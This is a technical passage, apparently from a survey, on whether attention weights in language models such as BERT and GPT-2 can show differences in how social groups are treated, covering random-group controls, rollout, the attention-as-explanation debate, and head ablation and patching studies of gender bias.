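*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used this control to study predictions rather than attention. In its data, 5,002 annotators made 111,780 judgments about whether online comments were toxic. The basic model was RoBERTa with a separate final layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group between RoBERTa and the annotators' layers. A third version had the same group layers, but the researchers shuffled the annotators among the groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes.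 The table gives average F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 and here count toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Nonbinary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |

None of the differences between the versions was statistically significant, for these groups or the others in the study. In the last row, adding layers for real age groups raised the average score for the youngest annotators by 1.05 points, while adding layers for random groups raised it by 1.13 points. Without the random-group control, the first increase might have looked like a small benefit of knowing the annotators' age.

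This does not prove that the groups judge toxicity alike. The model already had a layer for each annotator, which may have captured any information the annotator's group would have added. The group layers were also linear, so attention modules might behave differently.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger and newer model, the decoder Llama 3 8B, on five kinds of judgment, including politeness and offensiveness, training it with 30 random seeds per setting. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions for people who also appeared in the training data but barely helped for new people.

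The researchers traced the improvement to annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. Those attributes identified a single person, so the model could learn that person's habits. It improved little for annotators who shared their combination with many others. A group module could also learn the habits of individuals. If a few people write most of a group's questions, the module's attention may reflect those people rather than the group.

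Other studies did find benefits from demographic information. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, built on the encoder ModernBERT, that sends each input to different subnetworks depending partly on the annotator's demographics. It predicted toxicity ratings better than all the rival models in every demographic group. However, the rival models had different designs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from using the real groups rather than from the design.

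*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) compares real demographics with shuffled ones for predicting individual judgments of hate speech. It covers four settings and uses a ranking score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In one setting, the score was 64.73 from the text alone, 64.54 with shuffled demographics and 66.01 with real ones. In the other three, real demographics added at most 0.18 points. The clear gain came when annotators disagreed little in the training data and a lot in the test data, and the model was of a kind suited to using demographics. Real groups can therefore carry information that random groups do not, and shuffling can reveal it, but the benefit depends on the data and the model.

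### Repeating the training

Random groups show how much two modules differ when the division means nothing. A single training run for each division is not enough, because the random seed alone can change what a model learns. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 versions of BERT-base that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. They then used these models to build systems that decide whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly each system's gender preferences correlated with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, although overall accuracy was nearly the same.

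Attention also varies with the seed, though not always by much. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained eight recurrent networks with different seeds on each task. The attention weights were similar across seeds for short movie reviews but close to arbitrary for hospital records of patients without diabetes. Researchers who compare group modules therefore have to measure this variation for their own model and texts.

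Sellam and colleagues also showed the benefit of pairing repeated runs. They trained each of the 25 models further on text with swapped pronouns. The correlations from before and after this training overlapped, but comparing each model with its own earlier version revealed an average drop of 0.162 (p = 0.001). To compare two group modules in the same way, researchers can start both from the same model with the same seed, calculate the difference in attention, and repeat this with other seeds.

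### Testing an attention difference between modules

With both controls, the test is simple. The researcher calculates the attention difference for the real groups, averaged over several seeds, and then does the same for R random divisions of the same people. If k of these give a difference at least as large, ignoring its sign, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(R + 1).

With 19 random divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Suppose the expert module gives money words 0.010 more attention than the novice module, and 4 of the 19 random divisions give a difference of at least 0.010. Then p is 5/20, or 0.25, and there is no good evidence that expertise matters. The 0.010 difference could still be highly significant in a test over thousands of posts, but so would the differences between most random groups.

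The random divisions should match the real one in everything except how people are assigned to groups. They need the same group sizes, because a module trained on fewer questions may differ for that reason alone. Each also needs as many seeds as the real division, because an average over five runs varies less than a single run. The researcher should shuffle people rather than questions, because shuffling questions would spread each person's habits over both random groups and make them too similar, so the real groups would look unusual by comparison.

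Differences in topic can also skew the comparison. If more Americans ask questions in the finance forum, their module may attend more to money words even if Americans and others ask the same questions within each forum. Shuffling people only among those who use the same forum gives the random groups roughly the same mix of topics as the real ones.

An attention difference between real groups may reflect more than chance despite the 2023 result of Orlikowski and colleagues, because two modules can attend to different words and still predict equally well. But where modules for real groups predict no better than modules for random ones, their accuracy isn't evidence that they learned something about the groups, so the attention difference has to pass the test on its own. If it does, one can split the people in each real group into two halves and train new modules on each half. A difference between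 experts and novices that appears in both halves is unlikely to come from the habits of a few people.

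## What an attention weight leaves out

The comparisons so far took a larger attention weight to mean a stronger link. If the weight from "nurse" to "she" is larger than the weight to "he", the model has computed something different for the two pronouns. But the weights alone don't show how much either pronoun affects the representation of "nurse" or the model's output, because each weight is only one factor in a long calculation.

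### The vector behind the weight

When a head updates "nurse", it multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "she" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. "She" then adds a vector of length 0.2, over three times as long as the separator's 0.06, even though the separator has six times the weight.

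Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT. They computed the size of a token's contribution as

‖α f(x)‖ = α ‖f(x)‖,

where α is the attention weight, f(x) is the token's value after the head's output matrix, and the double bars stand for length. In 992 passages from Wikipedia, the lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 percent around their mean. In the head with the greatest variation, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For ordinary words, length was almost unrelated to weight (a rank correlation of −0.06), so a high weight gives no hint of whether the vector behind it is long or short.

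Rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. This matters when one group's names are rarer than another's. If the attention weight from "nurse" is 0.05 to a common name whose vector has a length of 2, and 0.04 to a rare name whose vector has a length of 3, multiplying weight by length gives contributions of 0.10 and 0.12. The rare name contributes more even though its attention weight is lower.

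Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether this measure links words more accurately than attention weights do. In a German-to-English translation system, they matched each English word with the German word that had the highest weight, and then with the one that made the largest contribution. Compared with human matches, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 percent for weights and 25.0 percent for contributions. The average over all layers was above 60 percent for both, so the correction helps but doesn't make every layer reliable.

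A vector's length also doesn't measure its direction. "She" and "he" could add vectors of equal length that point in different directions, and the model's knowledge of gender would then lie in that difference. Contributions from two heads can also cancel when the layer adds them.

### Where attention goes when a head has nothing to do

Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no word in the sentence is relevant. In BERT, much of it goes to the separators. Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to separators works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing, partly because in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns attended mostly to a separator. They thought it unlikely that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, since separators gave over 90 percent of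 their attention to themselves and each other.

To test this, they calculated how much a small change in each weight would change BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 onward, changing the attention to separators had almost no effect. This is possible because the separators' high weights tended to multiply short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length for separators.

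Researchers now call tokens that absorb attention this way attention sinks. They are also common in decoders, and Maiorca and colleagues mention methods that save memory on long texts by discarding other tokens but keeping the sinks. *A Primer in BERTology* reports that the share of attention special tokens absorb changes with fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), and *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention on either special token when the input was program code. If the weight on "she" falls after fine-tuning, the cause may therefore be a stronger sink rather than a weaker association.

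In heads with a strong sink, it is usually better to keep the original weights than to rescale the rows after deleting special tokens, because those tokens' value vectors tend to be short. In the earlier example, "nurse" gave the two pronouns equal weights, and its link to "she" looked stronger only after rescaling. If the special tokens' value vectors are close to zero and the two pronouns' value vectors are equally long, the pronouns do contribute equally.

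### Later layers attend to mixtures of words

In the first layer, the vector at the position of "women" represents only that word and its place in the sentence. Each layer then adds information from other words, so by layer 10 an attention weight on that position applies to a mixture of "women" and the words around it.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated the composition of these mixtures in BERT. They calculated how much a small change in each input token would change the vector at a given position, and converted the results into shares. For texts averaging 58 tokens, a token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. The final figure is still about six times what each token would have if all shares were equal. In the last two layers,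 another token had the largest share at 30 percent of positions.

Even so, Brunner and colleagues could identify a last-layer vector's original token 93 percent of the time, using a simple learned transformation. It is therefore reasonable to speak of attention to the position of "women", but in a late layer, most of the information a head draws from that position may have come from other positions.

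Attention weights can mislead a group comparison in two ways. In "women are emotional", a head in a late layer that attends from "emotional" to the position of "women" may partly be drawing on information that came from "emotional" in an earlier layer. Information about gender can also reach "emotional" without any direct attention to "women", if "are" draws on "women" in one layer and "emotional" draws on "are" in the next.

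### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a partial repair called attention rollout, which follows attention through all the layers back to the input words. Because each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector, rollout first mixes the attention matrix W, averaged over heads, with the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself:

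A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

It then multiplies the matrices layer by layer. If R_l is the rollout after layer l, then R_1 = A_1 and

R_l = A_l R_(l−1).

Take "women are emotional" and two layers, with invented weights and no special tokens. The rows show attention to "women", "are" and "emotional", in that order:

| Attending token | Original weights | After mixing with I |
|---|---|---|
| women, layer 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
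| are, layer 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |
| emotional, layer 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
| emotional, layer 2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 |

Three routes lead from "emotional" in layer 2 back to the input word "women". The route through the position of "women" has a weight of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, the one through "are" has 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and the one through the earlier vector of "emotional" has 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070. The total is 0.19, compared with a direct weight of 0.05 in layer 2, and the largest part passes through "are".

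Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the classification marker's original attention weights in the last layer, and 0.71 with its rollout weights. The benefit was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, after fine-tuning to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The correlation with a different measure of importance, based on gradients, rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

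"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also tests BERT on two sentences with a hidden pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", rollout from the hidden word to "author" and "Sara" matched the pronoun BERT preferred, while the last layer's original weights did not. In "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love", rollout did not match BERT's preference either. Only a related method, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow, matched it. Two sentences are too few to recommend either method for work on gender.

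Rollout also keeps several problems of the raw attention weights. It usually averages over heads, so opposite leanings can cancel, and it ignores the lengths of the value vectors. Its rows still sum to 1, so the mean over all pairs is still 1/n. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes how attention spreads, not exactly how the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, for image models, that the result is the same whichever answer the model favors. So rollout could show that "she" reached a prediction about "nurse", but not whether it made "nurse" more or less likely.

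### Different weights with the same result

Suppose three tokens have values with one entry each: 1 for "women", 2 for "are" and 3 for "emotional". Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2.0. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same output, so this change doubles the weight on "women" without affecting the rest of the model.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output whenever a text is long enough. Let n be the number of tokens and d the number of entries in a value vector. The head's output has d entries, so fixing it sets at most d conditions on the n weights in a row, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds one more. When n is greater than d + 1, the weights can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. The softmax makes every weight positive, so small enough changes keep them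 all positive.

In BERT-base, d is 64, so the problem is certain to arise only in texts of more than 65 tokens. In a test sentence of 12 tokens, the output normally determines the weights, unless one value happens to be a weighted average of others. The problem therefore arises in news articles and long forum posts, but rarely in paired test sentences.

For longer texts, Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They called the rest effective attention. It matched the original weights exactly for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and less closely as texts grew toward 128. It also lacked the peak of attention to separators that the original weights show in BERT's middle layers. But effective attention can be negative, so one can't read it as a share.

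The proof assumes the weights can take any values, but a real head computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounted for this computation and found that the number of dimensions in the key vectors also matters. When that number is small, a head can produce only some patterns of weights, which may rule out many of the alternatives.

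### What attracts attention in 67 models

A group word may also receive more attention for reasons unrelated to the group. In October 2026, Maiorca and colleagues examined this in the 67 decoders whose head-averaged attention profiles were so similar. They averaged all the models' profiles for 550 English texts, removed the effect of position, and tried to predict what remained from properties of the words.

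Grammatical role, which included a word's part of speech and how many other words depend on it, was the best single predictor of the profile. Surface form, such as length and capital letters, was second, followed by how predictable the word and its successor were, and then by how common the word was. Predictions from all the properties together had a correlation of 0.52 with the actual profile. An individual model's profile had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of the others, so the properties leave much of what the models share unexplained.

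Paired sentences hold grammar almost constant, since "she" and "he" play the same role, but they don't control for how predictable each pronoun is. After "the nurse said", "he" is usually less expected than "she", and an unexpected word may attract a different amount of attention from every later word. Such a difference would still stem from an association between nurses and women, but it would not be specific to the link between "nurse" and the pronoun. Measuring the attention that the pronoun receives from a neutral word in the same sentence, such as "tired", would help to distinguish this general effect from a specific link.

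### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, these doubts became a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if it does, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They tested both expectations on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions, mainly using recurrent networks with a single row of attention weights per text.

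For the first test, Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in the word would change the prediction. They compared the ranking by gradient with the ranking by attention weight using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word on its own, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the correlations, because the vector at each position could contain information from any word.

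The second test shuffled a trained model's attention weights, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. Shuffling often made little difference to the prediction, and the search often found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. In one negative movie review, most of the attention could move from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. But moving the attention did change the prediction for patients with diabetes, whose records tend to contain a few telling words.

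In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the layer that uses them. They set weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But for 84 to 90 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither changed the predicted class in their main recurrent models.

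They then removed items one by one until the predicted class changed. Removing items in order of attention took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ordering by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that mix context into each word's representation, ordering by gradients took fewer removals for over half of the texts. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This is consistent with Jain and Wallace's suspicion that mixing is a large part of the problem.

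### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations with other measures but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average movie review has 179 weights and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that another combination gives the same number. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be valid.

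Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training the same networks with equal weights for every word. On two sets of news articles, accuracy hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so researchers could learn little from altering the weights there. On the diabetes task, accuracy fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than changing the weights of one text at a time, but it worked. For the movie reviews, one network's attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original weights, out of a maximum of 0.69. Its accuracy was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

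To test whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals, they used each set to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives the network's accuracy on the same scale.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
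| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, and the alternative weights did much worse on three of them. So the original weights contained information about which words matter, even though the recurrent network could have made the same predictions with different weights.

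The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that one can often change the weights without changing the prediction, so the weights can't be treated as the one true account of how a model reached its answer. The reply also shows that the weights are not arbitrary. For research on groups, this means that a consistent attention difference can be evidence of something the model learned, but can't establish that the prediction depended on it. Attention weights can also understate how much a model relies on gender words, as Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020).

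### From recurrent classifiers to encoders

Attention weights can also be misleading in transformers, though Gaci and colleagues were right that this dispute concerned mostly recurrent networks. In the recurrent classifiers, everything the output layer received had passed through one row of attention weights. BERT has many attention heads, and each layer also passes a token's existing vector along without any attention, so there are more reasons a single weight might not matter. Transformers also mix information between words heavily, and such mixing was the likely cause of the poor results in recurrent networks.

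Mixing has the same effect in Abnar and Zuidema's small encoder. In the first layer, where the vectors still represent single words, the correlation between the classification marker's attention and the effect of blanking out words was 0.69. In the second layer, it was only 0.10. Averaging over all layers would combine weights that track influence fairly well with weights that hardly track it.

How informative attention weights are may also depend on the type of attention. Transformers compute scores with dot products, whereas the main results of Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter come from additive attention, which uses a small network. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ranked vectors by how much information each carries about the output and compared this with their ranking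 by attention weight. The two rankings matched better for additive attention than for dot-product attention. None of their models was a transformer, and they simplified dot-product attention for classification, so the result is only a hint that transformer weights might be less informative.

More recent evidence is moderately favorable to attention, though it comes from decoders. Maiorca and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B was to each word in 85 texts. The average attention a word received correlated at 0.53 with this sensitivity, and at 0.64 after they multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector. When they compared the attention for one text with the sensitivity for another, the correlation was only 0.02.

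The attention that decoders give each word also correlates with the word's influence in models that have no attention. In four Mamba-type models, the output's sensitivity to each word had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention profile of the 67 decoders, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Attention received thus seems to reflect which words matter for predicting a text, whatever mechanism the model uses. A correlation between attention and influence doesn't prove that the influence passed through the attention weights.

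These figures are also averages over every head and every attending word. A comparison of social groups uses the weight between two particular words, often in a few selected heads, where the errors described above are less likely to average out. A more direct test of such a weight is to change the head and see whether the output changes.

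## Testing whether the heads that differ affect the output

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues ran such a test in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Here the cause was the gender of a pronoun, the effect was a change in GPT-2's predictions, and the intermediate steps were heads and individual neurons.

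One of their sentences begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which suits the nurse, or "was screaming", which suits the farmer. The researchers divided the probability of "was screaming" by that of "was caring", then did the same after replacing "she" with "he". If the ratio is 0.5 with "she" and 1.5 with "he", the total effect of the replacement is 1.5/0.5 − 1 = 2.

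To measure how much of the effect passes through one head, they kept "she" in the sentence but replaced the head's attention weights with those from the sentence with "he". If this raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.6, the indirect effect is 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2, a tenth of the total effect. To measure the effect that doesn't depend on that head, they used the sentence with "he" but kept the head's weights from the sentence with "she".

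The effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads, mostly in the middle layers. These effects are stronger evidence than a difference in attention weights, because changing a head's weights changed the prediction. They don't fully establish that the head links nurses with women, however, because GPT-2 may assign "caring" a higher probability after "she" whoever is being described. Separating the two associations would require sentences without occupations.

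### Three ways to change a head

Later studies use variants of three interventions. The table shows the result of applying each one to the invented head from the first section, which gave "code" an output of (0.76, 0.33) in "women write code". The calculations use the same value vector for "men" and "women".

| Intervention | Weights to the three words | Output for "code" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.76, 0.33) |
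| Switching off the head | none | (0, 0) |
| Patching in the weights from "men write code" | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | (0.58, 0.58) |
| Halving the weight on "women" | 0.33, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.42, 0.33) |

In each case, the researcher runs the rest of the model on the changed output and compares the final prediction with the original.

Switching off a head is also called ablation, masking or pruning. It doesn't require a paired sentence, but later layers may never have received an output of zero from that head in training, so some of the damage can come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts.

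Patching copies activity that the model produced for the paired sentence. One can copy only the attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did, or the head's whole output, which also reflects differences between the value vectors. The two sentences need the same number of tokens.

Rescaling multiplies the attention weight on a chosen word by a factor such as 0.5, and is the most direct test of whether attention to that word matters. The head's total attention also falls unless the researcher raises the other weights to compensate.

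### Pruning the heads that help detect stereotypes

In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, RoBERTa, and the small and base versions of T5 and Flan-T5. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a classifier on its output (or, for the T5 models, the decoder) to distinguish stereotypical sentences from others. They then estimated how much each head contributed to the classifier's accuracy.

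They used Shapley values for this, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Starting with every head switched off, they switched heads on in a random order, recorded how much accuracy each one added, and averaged over 250 orders. Suppose accuracy is 0.50 without heads A and B, 0.70 with A alone, 0.60 with B alone and 0.75 with both. Head A adds 0.20 if it is switched on first and 0.15 if it is switched on second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.175. B's is 0.075.

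The highest-ranked 15 to 30 percent of heads (about 22 to 43 heads in BERT-base) accounted for most of the detection performance. The strongest were mainly in the upper layers. In the T5 models, pruning every attention head in the decoder changed accuracy by less than 4 percent, so detection took place mostly in the encoder. But the rankings depended heavily on the test sentences. Within a model, rankings from two datasets had rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.42. Ma and colleagues suspected that many heads serve similar functions, so that different heads get the credit under different random orders.

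They also examined which words the top five heads attended to most, using a second method to filter out function words and special tokens. For sentences about Muslims, "terrorists" ranked first in both BERT and RoBERTa. But these words could come only from the test sentences, many of which people had written as examples of stereotypes. A head that attends to "terrorists" in such a sentence may be helping the classifier recognize the stereotype, whether or not the model favors that stereotype.

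To test whether the same heads affect what a model prefers, Ma and colleagues pruned them and measured three scores on StereoSet. The stereotype score is the one Gaci and colleagues used, with 50 as the ideal. The language modeling score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one. The third score combines them:

combined score = language modeling score × min(s, 100 − s)/50,

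where s is the stereotype score. Pruning raised the combined score in all six models. With 62 heads removed from T5-base, it rose by 3.09 points, the stereotype score came within 0.11 of 50, and the language modeling score also improved.

This is good evidence that the pruned heads influence the model's preferences, but the combined score can rise even when pruning makes the model worse at language. For example, a model with a language modeling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If pruning lowers these to 80 and 52, the combined score rises to 76.8. Something similar happened in Flan-T5-base. Pruning 11 heads gave the best result that did no harm to language modeling, but pruning 131 gave a higher combined score. Ma and colleagues also highlighted the number of pruned heads at which each model scored best. They had over a hundred numbers to choose from,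 so the best one would probably show some improvement even if the ranking were poor.

The pruned encoders kept most of their general ability. Most scores on a set of standard language tasks changed by no more than about three points, though RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 72.56 to 67.15 percent on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. Pruning BERT by RoBERTa's ranking, or RoBERTa by BERT's, improved the combined score at some points, but less consistently than pruning each model by its own ranking.

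### Switching off the heads selected with SEAT

The heads that Yang and colleagues selected in BERT gave more attention to the group word in stereotypical sentences than in edited versions of them. Yang and colleagues also switched these heads off. The table shows the SEAT effect size for gender and the pseudo-perplexity, which measures how badly BERT predicts hidden words.

| Heads switched off | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
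|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing three heads reduced the measured association by a tenth and hardly affected BERT's predictions. Removing the other 42 as well brought no further reduction. An attention difference averaged over all 45 heads is therefore a poor guide to how much any one of them contributes. The selection method partly explains this, because it estimates the effect of turning one head down slightly while all the others stay at full strength, and switching off 45 heads at once is a much larger change.

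Yang and colleagues had also used SEAT to select the heads, which made a lower SEAT score unsurprising, so they repeated the test with Kurita's measure. This measure compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in a sentence with a hidden word. A score of 0 means no association.

| Heads switched off | Career and family | Math and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
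| 10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

This only partly confirms what Yang and colleagues thought it did. The two associations with the arts weakened, but the one between gender and career hardly changed and ended up stronger with all 45 heads off. The researchers also didn't switch off random heads for comparison. Switching off dozens of heads makes BERT's predictions much worse, which could change the scores even if the heads had nothing to do with gender.

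### No head for gender alone

A head that carries information about gender may carry other information too. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff show this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), a study of five encoders used for search. Each encoder turns the query into one vector and the document into another, and the document's score is their dot product.

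The test documents came in female, male and neutral versions, such as an article on why nursing is a great career choice for "women", "men" or "you". All 118 queries were gender-neutral. In every model, gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and male versions higher than female ones.

Chen and colleagues then located the source of these differences by patching. They ran the lower-scoring version and the higher-scoring one, saved the activity from both, and ran the lower-scoring one again with one piece of activity copied from the other. They measured the effect as

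(s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²),

where each s is a document's score. If the scores are 10 and 12 and patching raises the first to 11, the effect is 1/√5, or 0.45. If they are 10 and 10.2 and patching raises the first to 10.1, the effect is only 0.10. Both patches close half the gap, but the formula gives less weight to documents whose versions hardly differed to begin with.

Patching showed that the difference was already present in the vectors of the gendered words before the first layer. To find the heads that pass it on, the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, not everything the first component affects. In the models based on DistilBERT, which has 72 heads, the effects were concentrated in five heads in the last two layers. The same heads mattered whether the comparison was male with female or either with neutral. In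 a fifth model, MiniLM, the effects were weaker and spread over more heads.

Mean ablation of these heads reduced the score differences, most clearly between male and female versions. But the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions remained. In those documents, the neutral word often also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral version scored higher. When Chen and colleagues left these documents out, the ablation had a more uniform effect.

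They concluded that the heads carry signals about both gender and word matching. The heads' attention weights support this, because words that also occurred in the query received more attention in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. This kind of encoder processes the document without access to the query, so the heads can't be comparing the two. More likely, they pass on words that help identify the document's subject, including "women".

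The study also shows that a layer's attention weights do not always reflect how much it affects the output. In a DistilBERT model that represents the document by the vector of its classification marker, patching had the strongest effects in the last layer, but the marker's attention to gendered words was about the same there as in the layer before.

### Removing part of a head's output

Switching off a head that has several functions removes all of them. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) proposes a more selective method called ROBIN, which ranks heads with gradients and then removes only the part of each head's output that changes with gender. Jahan tested it on two encoders, BERT and DistilBERT, and two decoders, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2.

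For each chosen head, ROBIN takes up to 400 pairs of sentences that differ in their pronouns, subtracts the head's output for one from its output for the other, and finds the four directions in which these differences are largest. If the rows of V are these directions, the new output is

x′ = x − VᵀVx.

Suppose a head outputs (0.76, 0.33) and gender changes only the first entry. ROBIN would leave (0, 0.33), while zeroing the whole head would leave (0, 0). The table shows the results for 20 heads. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities the model gives the two pronouns, and lower loss means better language modeling. The zeroing results are for heads chosen by their average gradient.

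| Model | Gap before | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Loss before | Loss, heads zeroed | Loss, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN reduced the gap in all four models and did much less damage than zeroing. Both methods selected heads by ranking them, and the selections mostly overlapped, so ROBIN's advantage probably comes from removing less of each head. This fits the finding that such heads in search encoders also have other functions.

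It is less clear whether ROBIN reduced stereotypes, because the gap also shrinks if a model gets worse at predicting pronouns in general. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" fall from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.06 and 0.02, the gap drops from 40 points to 4, though "he" is still three times as likely. The ranking of heads averages the size of the gradients for the two sentences in a pair instead of comparing them, so a head that helps predict both pronouns equally can also rank high.

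Jahan used the same sentences to rank the heads, estimate the directions and measure the gap, and notes that this may favor the method. In a separate check on StereoSet, the stereotype score moved slightly away from 50, from 54.75 to 55.75 in BERT and from 60.16 to 61.68 in GPT-2. Jahan doesn't claim that ROBIN identifies the cause of biased outputs or makes a model fairer in use.

### Rescaling attention to the people in a question

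ATLAS, a method by Adiga and colleagues, changes attention weights directly. They designed it for decoders and for questions that the text doesn't answer. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. They measure bias by dividing the probability of the more likely answer by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

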